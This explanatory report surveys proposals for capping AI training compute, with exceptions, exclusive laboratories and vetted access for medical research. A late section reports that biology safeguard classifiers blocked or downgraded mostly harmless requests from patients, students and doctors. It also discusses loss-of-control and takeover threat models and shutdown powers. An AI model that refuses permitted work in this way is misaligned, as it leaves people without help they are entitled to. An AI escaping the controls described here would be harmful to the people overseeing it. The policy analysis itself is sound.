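# Reserving AI models above a compute cap for supervised scientific and medical use

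## Why would a compute cap need an exception for science and medicine?

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well on a large body of text, images or other data. Models trained with more calculation have generally been more capable. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have therefore proposed a compute cap, a legal limit on how much calculation may be used to train a model. Under a cap, nobody would build the most powerful systems, and most of the world would keep using weaker or more specialised AI.

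Some of these proposals would make an exception for a supervised institution, or a few licensed ones, to train, hold or use models above the cap for purposes such as medical research. A cap needs such an exception because it limits the amount of computation used to make a model, whatever the model is for. A system for oncologists is therefore subject to the same limit as a system for hackers.

### What a cap counts

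Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a computer's speed.) According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, one of the lower proposed caps.

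Caps limit compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a system will be able to do. Limiting capability directly would make more sense, as advocates of caps admit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer a limit on what a trained system can do. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as the owners of the chips can check the figure. Compute also tracks capability fairly well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring broader ability. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a cap will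 generally end up with a weaker model.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three every year. A fixed cap would therefore allow stronger models each year, which is why their draft also restricts research into training methods.

Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they advise against using it alone to decide what restrictions a model should face. The laws they considered worked roughly that way. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks, but may still build it. A cap, by contrast, prohibits models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler also observe that some high-compute models may pose little danger,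 and they want regulators to be able to lift precautions that prove unnecessary. An exception is one way to do that under a cap.

### What the advocates of tool AI want to keep

Proposals for a cap usually describe the AI that would remain. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls it tool AI, meaning systems that do useful work under human direction. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above expert level. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and still manageable. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

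The cap is meant to keep developers from reaching the point where all three meet, because Aguirre is concerned about several harms. The first is loss of control. He compares a person in charge of a vastly superhuman system to a fern trying to run General Motors. Even if the company's rules told everyone to obey the fern, the difference in speed and understanding would make the rule meaningless. The second is misuse, since a system that supplies expert skill on demand would let people make weapons without recruiting specialists who might refuse. The third is racing. Companies want a share of the world's wages, governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, and each has a reason to cut corners because the others might. Aguirre also expects concentrated power and mass unemployment.

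He wants to keep most of what people hope for from AI in science. For medicine, he advises giving powerful tools to human biologists, chemists and medical researchers instead of building a data centre full of artificial ones. He concedes that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases." But he argues that waiting is the lesser mistake, because the benefits will still be there later and almost everyone will get to enjoy them, whereas humanity may not get a second attempt if it rushes and loses control.

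That "almost" leaves out the people who die of a curable disease during the wait, and the case for an exception is made largely on their behalf. Aguirre's plan has no such exception. Training and deployment above his cap stay illegal until countries agree to raise it. In a note, however, he endorses a rival plan that would send all frontier development through a single international body, though he doubts that governments could soon find the will for it.

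### Where the limits would sit

The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four of them: those in the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), the rival plan that Aguirre endorses.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lower level at which oversight begins |
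|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring and approval) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none specified |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (registration) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) |

Aguirre would also cap a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, and Miotti's group would cap it at 10^19 FLOP/s. Earlier plans set even lower training thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Some of those plans reserved everything above a certain threshold for one international laboratory, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium.

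None of these numbers marks a known boundary between safe and dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they chose a low figure. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the level they would monitor in a week and the level they would prohibit in two years.

The height of the cap also determines whether an exception could cover existing models or only future ones. When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no existing model had used that much, so an exception would have concerned only future models. He put the leading models of the time at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If that pace held, a developer at 10^26 FLOP in March 2025 would have reached 10^27 towards the end of 2026. The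 leading models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, so an exception to a cap at that level could have covered them.

### The models that already exist

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, whose weights anyone can download. A government that adopted the draft would therefore have to decide what to do about systems already in daily use.

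The draft agreement would let operators keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and the commentary mentions versions of ChatGPT already in service as a legitimate use. It would not recall weights that developers have published, because Scher and colleagues think that would be impossible. But any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as "post-training" and may not exceed 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. This limit is meant to let people keep using the models they have without making them much stronger.

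This leniency rests on a judgement from August 2025, when it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that anyone could use existing models to make much progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task. They accept that this could change, and argue that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control running models as well as training them. So the later such an agreement comes into force, the more existing models it might have to restrict, and the more an exception for scientists would determine who keeps access to systems that everyone used to have.

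The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, so long as the work does not advance general cognitive ability. The agreement's technical body may also authorise "carveouts" for activities that its director-general considers safe. The draft's examples include medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A carveout may allow training above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight. The United States and China would each hold a veto.

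So even the strictest of the four proposals allows some medical training above its limit. However, it permits an activity rather than setting up a laboratory with a standing right to exceed the cap. (The draft does include a jointly monitored development project, but as one of the conditions that might have to be in place before the restrictions end.) It is hard to tell how much a medical exception could cover. A narrow model that needs a lot of compute would fit easily, but a general model intended for medical use would fit poorly because the draft also restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose systems. The draft does not specify which rule would take precedence.

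### Two medical tools under one cap

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is the standard example of a scientific tool that could be built under a cap without an exception. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much. That puts AlphaFold at roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the level the MIRI draft would prohibit and one-fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would start.

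Developers usually build an assistant that reads a patient's history, searches the literature and discusses a diagnosis with a doctor by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it a little further on medical material. The fine-tuning may take little compute, but under Aguirre's accounting rule the assistant's training compute includes everything that went into the general model. If that model was the size of GPT-4, the assistant starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twenty times the MIRI draft's limit and twice Al Ramiah's, but a fiftieth of the limit that Aguirre and Miotti's group favour. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because so many downstream developers do it, but this would barely change the total because nearly all of the compute is in the base model.

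The separate limit on further training would allow a hospital to lightly adapt an old model, but it might not allow much more. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model the size of GPT-4, that is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what the draft allows without an exception.

One reply, which Aguirre mostly accepts, is that medicine can manage with tools of the first kind. As a compromise, he suggests that a developer could use half of the permitted compute for general training and half for a narrow range of tasks, which might produce superhuman skill in one field and near-human general competence. This is a reasonable idea, but another of his remarks weakens it. He notes that even a task as apparently narrow as driving requires extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for safety. Diagnosis seems to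 require at least as much breadth, because a patient can arrive with almost any problem, and the relevant fact may come from any part of medicine or from outside it.

Compute can also understate a system's risk. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and never acts on its own. Such a system might fall far below every cap in the table.

### Training, holding and using

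"Access to an above-cap model" can mean three different permissions, and an exception may grant one without the others.

Permission to train lets an institution create a new model. This step carries the most direct risk of losing control, because nobody knows what the model can do until it is built. Aguirre adds that once a costly system exists, its owners face great pressure to deploy it and other people have a reason to steal it, so he considers it dangerous to build first and judge safety afterwards.

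An institution permitted to hold the weights can keep a copy of the model on its own computers, run it without asking anyone, train it further and remove its safeguards. If the copy leaks, whoever receives it can do the same, and no regulator can take that ability away.

Permission to use the model lets a person send it questions or tasks and receive the results, while someone else keeps the weights. The host can refuse a request, record it or close the account. That makes use the easiest of the three to withdraw, although the host can't take back answers the person has already received.

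The MIRI draft would withhold permission to train new models above its limit, unless a carveout applies, but would largely leave people free to hold and use old ones. Aguirre would withhold permission for both training and deployment above his cap. An exclusive laboratory, the only institution legally allowed to build above-cap models, could train, hold and use them, and might allow outside scientists only to use them. For the medical assistant, the hospital needs permission only to use the model, and a trusted host needs permission to hold the weights. Someone also needs permission to train only if existing models aren't good enough for the job.

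## Who would be allowed to build above the cap?

Governments could allow above-cap training by one institution, a few licensed ones, or anyone who accepts supervision. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory that would build the most advanced AI while its member countries forbade everyone else to do so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Other plans share parts of this design, but many leave out the ban.

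### A ban on everyone else

Hausenloy and colleagues want to stop a dangerous AI system before it exists. They argue that audits of finished systems, which many proposals for regulating AI rely on, may come too late because a system could improve quickly during training. They point out that governments can regulate biological weapons without anybody building one first. For AI, an overseer would have to watch each large training run and be ready to abort it, and they conclude that all such training should happen in one tightly controlled place.

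This conclusion doesn't quite follow, since inspectors could also watch training at several licensed companies. But the paper contains a better reason for having only one laboratory, which is that it would have no legal competitors. Safer designs are likely to be slower or weaker than unsafe ones, a handicap known as a safety tax. A company that uses a safer design may lose its customers to one that doesn't, whereas a laboratory with no legal rivals can accept the handicap.

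Training runs that reached a set amount of compute would be illegal by default. Hausenloy and colleagues call this limit the "Horizon Threshold" and suggest 10^24 FLOP, the figure that Scher and colleagues also chose two years later. Hausenloy and colleagues also describe a lower "Frontier Threshold", but give no number for it. A training run that reached the lower threshold would face closer monitoring, strict reporting duties and regular audits by the country where it took place.

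At first, member governments would enforce the ban through cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Almost all AI companies work with one, according to Hausenloy and colleagues, and the providers already track the size of their customers' training runs. In the longer term, members would also have to control advanced AI chips. They would keep a directory of the chips and refuse to export them, their designs or the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

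How hard the ban would be to enforce depends on how many organisations could break it. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. But their limit is far below even the 2023 state of the art. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the limit allows, and sixteen H100 chips could eventually cross it. Many more than 100 organisations could therefore break the ban if they were patient, and checks on cloud providers would miss those that owned their chips.

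The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given ability. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would need to be about 10^22 by 2027 to keep out the same abilities. The 2027 limit would still be around sixty times the compute AlphaFold used, but it would leave much less room for larger scientific tools, and ordinary research would need the exception more often as the limit fell.

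Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientists outside MAGIC to keep working on safety problems, such as interpreting what happens inside a model or proving that its behaviour has limits. In one version of the plan, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", giving outsiders remote access to computing power and monitoring their use of it. This would let scientists use more compute without giving them an above-cap model.

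### Inside the laboratory

MAGIC's staff would work under conditions that resemble a weapons programme more than a university. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the site, which would be in a politically neutral place such as Singapore. Scientists would go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would know only part of the work. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and promise not to join similar projects after they left. That promise would matter mainly for countries outside the agreement, since similar projects would be illegal in every member country.

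Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The US military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It is a poor example because the project hid its work from the public but not from the Soviet Union, which received details of the bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's physicists.

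They admit that so much secrecy has a drawback, because safety research would probably advance faster if many groups tried different approaches, and researchers can do most of the work from anywhere. They therefore allow for "one laboratory" to mean one organisation with several sites, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each have their own scientific direction. They accept that this would be harder to secure.

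The laboratory would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant those at the level of GPT-4, rather than by trying to build something stronger than anyone else had. Next it would try to build systems that were about as capable but "provably safe". If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, but it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough if it could not prove a system safe.

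Hausenloy and colleagues think this requires a different way of building AI. Current models are "black boxes" in that nobody understands most of what happens inside them, and some of their abilities were discovered only after millions of people had used them. MAGIC would look for designs whose limits its staff could predict. One candidate, "cognitive emulation", tries to make a system reason in human-like steps. Another, the "open agency" model, keeps a system's picture of the world separate from the parts that plan and act.

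The paper acknowledges that there was little evidence in 2023 that such designs would work. Developers have no accepted method for proving that a general-purpose model is safe, so a laboratory that followed the stopping rule literally might never get past the second stage. If the rule were applied more loosely, somebody would have to decide what counts as proof. The paper mentions a monitoring agency that would check whether the best safety techniques were in use, but it gives no outside body the power to declare a system safe or unsafe, so MAGIC would apply the rule to itself.

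### The medical promise

Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC's first products would be scientific breakthroughs. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, extending what AlphaFold did for proteins, and they mention a cure for cancer and longer lives as possible results. Staff would check that each result posed no safety risk before releasing it. The member countries would then share it, and including one more country should cost little or nothing. MAGIC would move on to powerful general-purpose systems only after it had automated research in narrow fields and judged its systems safe enough.

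This exception is very restrictive, because at first outsiders could not train, hold or use the models. A hospital could not send a patient's history to a MAGIC model, because the model would run on a computer with no outside connection. The hospital would receive a finding, such as a drug design, after MAGIC had produced and checked it. Hausenloy and colleagues consider that member states might eventually deploy MAGIC's general-purpose systems, and they want those states to share the profits fairly, but this deployment would come at the end of the process.

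The order of work also weakens the medical case for the exception. If the first breakthroughs come from narrow systems, scientists might be able to build many of them legally without MAGIC. AlphaFold used far less compute than the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and Hausenloy and colleagues themselves write that narrow tools, such as those for medical imaging, would be unaffected. At this stage, an exclusive laboratory would help only with narrow systems that need more compute than the limit allows or help from a more general model, as some surely would. But a cure that depends on a general-purpose model has to wait until MAGIC shows that such a model is safe, and nobody knows how to do that.

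Checking results before release would also be hard. Some of MAGIC's most useful discoveries might be ways to get the same ability from a smaller black-box model. Hausenloy and colleagues would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because developers could apply such a method to the largest models and make them much stronger. Under this policy, a drug molecule would be fairly easy to release, but the method that found it might have to stay secret, which would make it harder for other scientists to check or extend the work.

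The benefits are also supposed to persuade countries to join. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China leading a first group of members and credibly promising that all other countries could join later. A country without its own AI industry would gain a share of the results and some influence over a technology it can't now control. For security, however, the most advanced research might be open only to scientists from some member countries. The other members would obey the ban and receive what the laboratory released.

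This creates a conflict between rewarding members and helping patients. A cure gives countries a reason to join only if those that stay out go without it, but if the cure costs little enough to share easily among members, withholding it from anyone else is hard to justify. Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing, and credit it with helping developing countries obtain and make medicines. TRIPS is an awkward precedent because it obliges most countries to grant patents on drugs, and poorer countries have obtained cheap copies mostly through its exceptions.

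The largest gap, which they acknowledge, is that they do not discuss whether governments would accept the ban or what laws it would require. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, could begin with national bans and turn these into a treaty.

### Later plans with a ban

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which turns the idea into a sequence of steps. *A Narrow Path* begins with measures meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. It then calls for international institutions, so that rivalry between countries or a secret project can't undo the first step. People would concentrate on the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control only in the last stage, called "Flourishing". These foundations include ways to measure intelligence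 and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

The plan's international research body is called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Like MAGIC, it would be the only place for frontier work, but the plan's cap is a thousand times higher, so ordinary companies could do much more. MAGIC and its ban would begin at about the same time, while the later plan's restrictions come first and are meant to hold even before GUARD has achieved anything.

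It also has a more concrete way to stop a model. In an emergency, an authority could call on the computing provider or the developer to shut the model down. One reader of the *A Narrow Path* summary objected that a shutdown would be expensive for the companies that had to carry it out, so they might hesitate. The reader suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. The same worry applies to an exclusive laboratory, perhaps more strongly, because its director would be stopping the only project of its kind in the world.

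The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would draw the line by risk. Its proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) sorts AI into tiers and would reserve only the very high-risk tier for a joint international laboratory. Others could still build lower-tier systems under rules suited to each tier. Unlike a pure compute limit, this approach could restrict the small but dangerous virology model that Aguirre worries about, and might allow a large model that only simulates proteins. But as with any limit on capability, somebody would have to judge a system before it exists, and developers would have good reason to argue that theirs belongs in a lower tier.

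### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

People often call plans like these a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory for particle physics. The phrase is confusing because people use it both for a project that would replace the leading AI developers and for one that would compete with them.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" that would merge the frontier efforts of many companies and countries into one secure civilian project, so that they could stop racing one another. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, instead describes a large European laboratory that would try to catch up with the American and Chinese leaders, at a cost of roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. This would add another developer to the race that Brundage wants to end. The plan would not restrict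 other developers, so there would be no cap for the laboratory to be exempt from.

The real CERN fits the second meaning better. It controls access to its own machines, including the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, but no law stops another country from building a bigger one. Fermilab, in the United States, ran a rival collider until 2011, and Japan has a major accelerator laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, as projects that keep control of a technology by concentrating it physically. They note that ITER is too expensive and complex for any single country to replicate.

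The expense of colliders protects CERN's position, but MAGIC needs a law to protect its own. A small company can already afford to reach MAGIC's compute limit, and the price falls as chips and algorithms improve.

CERN also differs from MAGIC in how it treats its results. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its findings or otherwise make them generally available. MAGIC would vet its findings first, and could have scientists imprisoned for revealing them. The Atomic Development Authority is a closer historical parallel. The United States proposed this international body after the Second World War to control dangerous nuclear technology, but it was never created.

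### Joint research without a ban

An institution can copy parts of CERN without training the most powerful models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Brundage and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of international body. Two of them would do research or supply technology, but neither would restrict what companies build.

The "AI Safety Project" is the one modelled on CERN and ITER. It would bring leading researchers together and give them a lot of computing power to work on making advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would get its models through agreements with the companies that built them. This is almost the reverse of MAGIC, because companies would train the models and the international laboratory would study them.

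Such a laboratory would depend on the companies' goodwill. Ho and colleagues warn that a researcher with access could copy a model's weights, use its outputs to imitate it, or learn how to reproduce it, so companies might refuse to share their best systems. They suggest giving researchers only the access their work requires. Those testing a model for dangerous abilities can often do so by sending it questions through a connection the company controls. Those studying a model's inner workings need the weights, but may not need those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues also fear that the project would draw safety experts away from the companies making the risky systems, and suggest that some researchers could hold posts at both.

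The "Frontier AI Collaborative" is closer to what a medical exception would need. It would build advanced AI or contract with companies for it, and supply it to people who would otherwise go without. Ho and colleagues compare it with Gavi, which finances vaccines for low-income countries and negotiates bulk contracts to buy them, and with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A company might never adapt a medical AI assistant to the languages and clinics of a poor country, or might charge more than those clinics could pay. The Collaborative could pay for the adaptation and set a lower price.

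However, the Collaborative would have to share its AI capabilities to do any good. A general-purpose model that helps a biologist in one country can help a weapon-maker in another, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could spread the most powerful systems widely without also spreading the danger. It might have to exclude countries that were likely to use AI for hostile purposes, or require members to accept safety rules. They also doubt that access is the main obstacle in many poor countries, which may lack the trained staff, infrastructure and local businesses to use an advanced model. Misuse would be less of a problem for MAGIC because it would export finished results, but it would face the same obstacle when a clinic lacked the means to use them.

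Ho and colleagues would have a separate body, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", set safety standards and possibly check that countries followed them. Countries that complied could receive access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward. This is similar to the bargain in MAGIC, except that governments could set up the rules without the laboratory, or keep the rules and abandon the laboratory if it failed.

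### What Europe is building

European governments have so far supported AI laboratories without banning others from building models above a compute cap. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with about €107 million. RAISE connects existing research centres and helps scientists obtain computing power, data and funding. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, has criticised it. Since 2018 he has campaigned for a European CERN for AI, a large central facility where researchers would work together, which is a much more ambitious plan than a network of existing centres.

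A second project is closer to the competitor that the Centre for Future Generations had in mind. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

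The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models and make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. That is a reasonable aim for Europe, but it has little to do with supervising a dangerous technology on the world's behalf. EFAI is also starting with only about a thirtieth of the money it needs, if the Centre for Future Generations was right about the cost of catching up.

### Hassabis at Davos, and after

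Demis Hassabis, the best-known supporter of a CERN for AI, heads Google DeepMind, one of the companies it might replace. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other big AI company in the world agreed to one. He replied, "I think so." Robert Wright recounted the exchange in a newsletter, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. Hassabis also said at Davos that he had long hoped for "an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together in a rigorous scientific way. He wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to take part, so that society could work out what it wanted from the technology.

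This is the first meaning of the phrase, since the question assumed that everyone else would have stopped. But Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright objected that it is easy to promise a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

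Hassabis made more modest proposals in another Davos conversation that week, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis asked for minimum safety standards for releasing AI and said that a slightly slower pace might be good if countries and companies could coordinate. The chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*, described a CERN-like organisation as "a million years" from the real world. Amodei said he would also prefer more time, but that the United States could not slow down while its adversaries were building the same technology, because an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. He wanted to stop selling those adversaries advanced chips instead.

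By July, Hassabis was promoting a quite different plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body. At first, they would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would check for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for a tendency to deceive. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

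Hassabis may still want a CERN for AI in the long run. But the plan he took to governments lets every company keep building and calls for each model to be examined once it exists, which Hausenloy and colleagues consider too late. His change of emphasis is some evidence that even a powerful supporter doesn't think governments could set up the joint laboratory soon.

### Does the laboratory distract from the limits?

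Some critics argued in 2026 that talk of a CERN for AI distracts from the more urgent work of agreeing a treaty that limits training and establishing inspections to check that countries obey it. The argument is strong against the European projects, which use some of the language of international science while adding to the number of frontier developers. A government can announce, fund and open a laboratory without accepting any limit on AI, and politicians who want to seem active may find that much easier than negotiating inspections.

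It also has some force against MAGIC. A laboratory can be exclusive only if governments can find and stop everyone else, so it can't exist until the limits and inspections do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows that limits can be designed without a laboratory. It relies on tracking chips and checking how people use them, because its main parties, the United States and China, would not trust each other. Medical researchers who need more compute could ask for an exemption. If negotiators also had to agree on a laboratory's site, staff, secrets and profits, they would have much more to argue about, which might delay the limits.

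Supporters can reply that a government that has given up its own AI industry will find it easier to keep obeying a ban if it receives medicines and some influence in return. This is why Hausenloy and colleagues make shared benefits central to their plan. They also deny that governments have to choose a single institution, and mention an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible companion to MAGIC. If the ban is to end one day, somebody also has to learn how to build powerful AI safely. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves room for a jointly monitored project.

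These replies show why governments might eventually want a laboratory, but not why the first agreement should include one, and the critics seem to be right on that point. A ban could prevent a dangerous training run even if there were no laboratory. Without a ban, the laboratory would be one more place where such a run could happen. *A Narrow Path* already follows roughly this order, with a ban first and a laboratory later. Waiting would harm patients whose treatment depends on an above-cap model, and the extent of that harm depends on how much medicine can do with narrow tools and carveouts.

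The table compares MAGIC with the main alternatives to it.

| Proposal | Who may build the most advanced models | Are others forbidden to? | Stated purpose | Who receives the outputs | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | One international laboratory | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | Develop advanced AI safely | Member countries, after safety checks | Failure to prove a system safe, as judged by MAGIC |
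| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody above 10^24 FLOP, except under a carveout | Yes | Prevent premature superintelligence and keep current uses of AI | Users of permitted applications | Refusal of a carveout, including by an American or Chinese veto |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Companies, and perhaps the Collaborative | No | Widen access to advanced AI | Underserved countries and groups | No stopping rule |
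| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Companies, whose models the project studies | No | Make AI reliable and harder to misuse | The public for safety findings, members for commercial ones | No stopping rule, but companies could withhold their models |
| European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations, EFAI) | The laboratory and all its competitors | No | Give Europe its own frontier AI | Mainly European users | The law that applies to any developer in the EU |
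| Standards body (Hassabis, in Axios) | Any company | No, but a model must eventually pass tests before release in the US | Find dangerous abilities before release | Customers, once a model passes | A failed test, or a slowdown across the industry |

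## How would scientists be vetted and given access?

MAGIC would keep its models in-house and send only results to its member countries. An exception could instead let outside scientists use an above-cap model while a trusted host kept the weights, but then somebody would have to choose the scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic started making such choices in 2026 through their trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public.

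The programmes follow roughly the same order. The company checks an institution, approves its purpose and users, gives those users a controlled place to work and monitors what they do there. It can later renew or withdraw the approval.

Access programs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test only part of an exception to a compute cap, because they restrict the use of models but not their training, and no cap applies to anyone else. A biologist whom OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic or download a somewhat weaker model without needing approval. If a single institution held every legal above-cap model, that biologist could not get one elsewhere, so mistaken rejections would do more harm.

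### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos, which only vetted users can use. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but they have different safeguards, chiefly the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for risky requests and harmful answers.

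When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable, the request goes to Opus 5, a weaker model that would be less useful to somebody making a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback". A chemist who asks Fable to help design a drug molecule will therefore get an answer from Opus.

That chemist can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the programme relaxes only the safeguards that get in the way of professional research and development in the life sciences. An approved vaccine researcher would get no more help than before with breaking into a computer.

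An institution with an exception could copy this arrangement, keeping one set of weights and loosening the filters for each group of users as it came to trust them. The drawback is that the version everyone uses also has the dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use them. OpenAI instead built a separate family of models for the life sciences, called GPT-Rosalind.

### What the biology filters blocked

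Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the model for weeks or months while it made the classifier more precise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but most users rarely ask about biology, so the average doesn't show how often those who did were blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

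In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Unless the new classifier also lets dangerous requests through, roughly 85% or more of the requests that triggered a fallback at launch were harmless. They would have included questions from patients trying to understand their lab results, students learning biology and doctors with clinical questions.

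The figure shows how crude the first filter was, but not how much research it had blocked. When Anthropic repeated the figure in September, it was referring only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about life sciences research and development still went to Opus. Anthropic had conceded in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

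A better classifier may not fix this. A question about the symptoms of measles is harmless whoever asks it, but a question about growing a virus may come from someone who needs to grow it to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. In such cases the company can't tell what the person intends from the request alone, so it has to find out who is asking.

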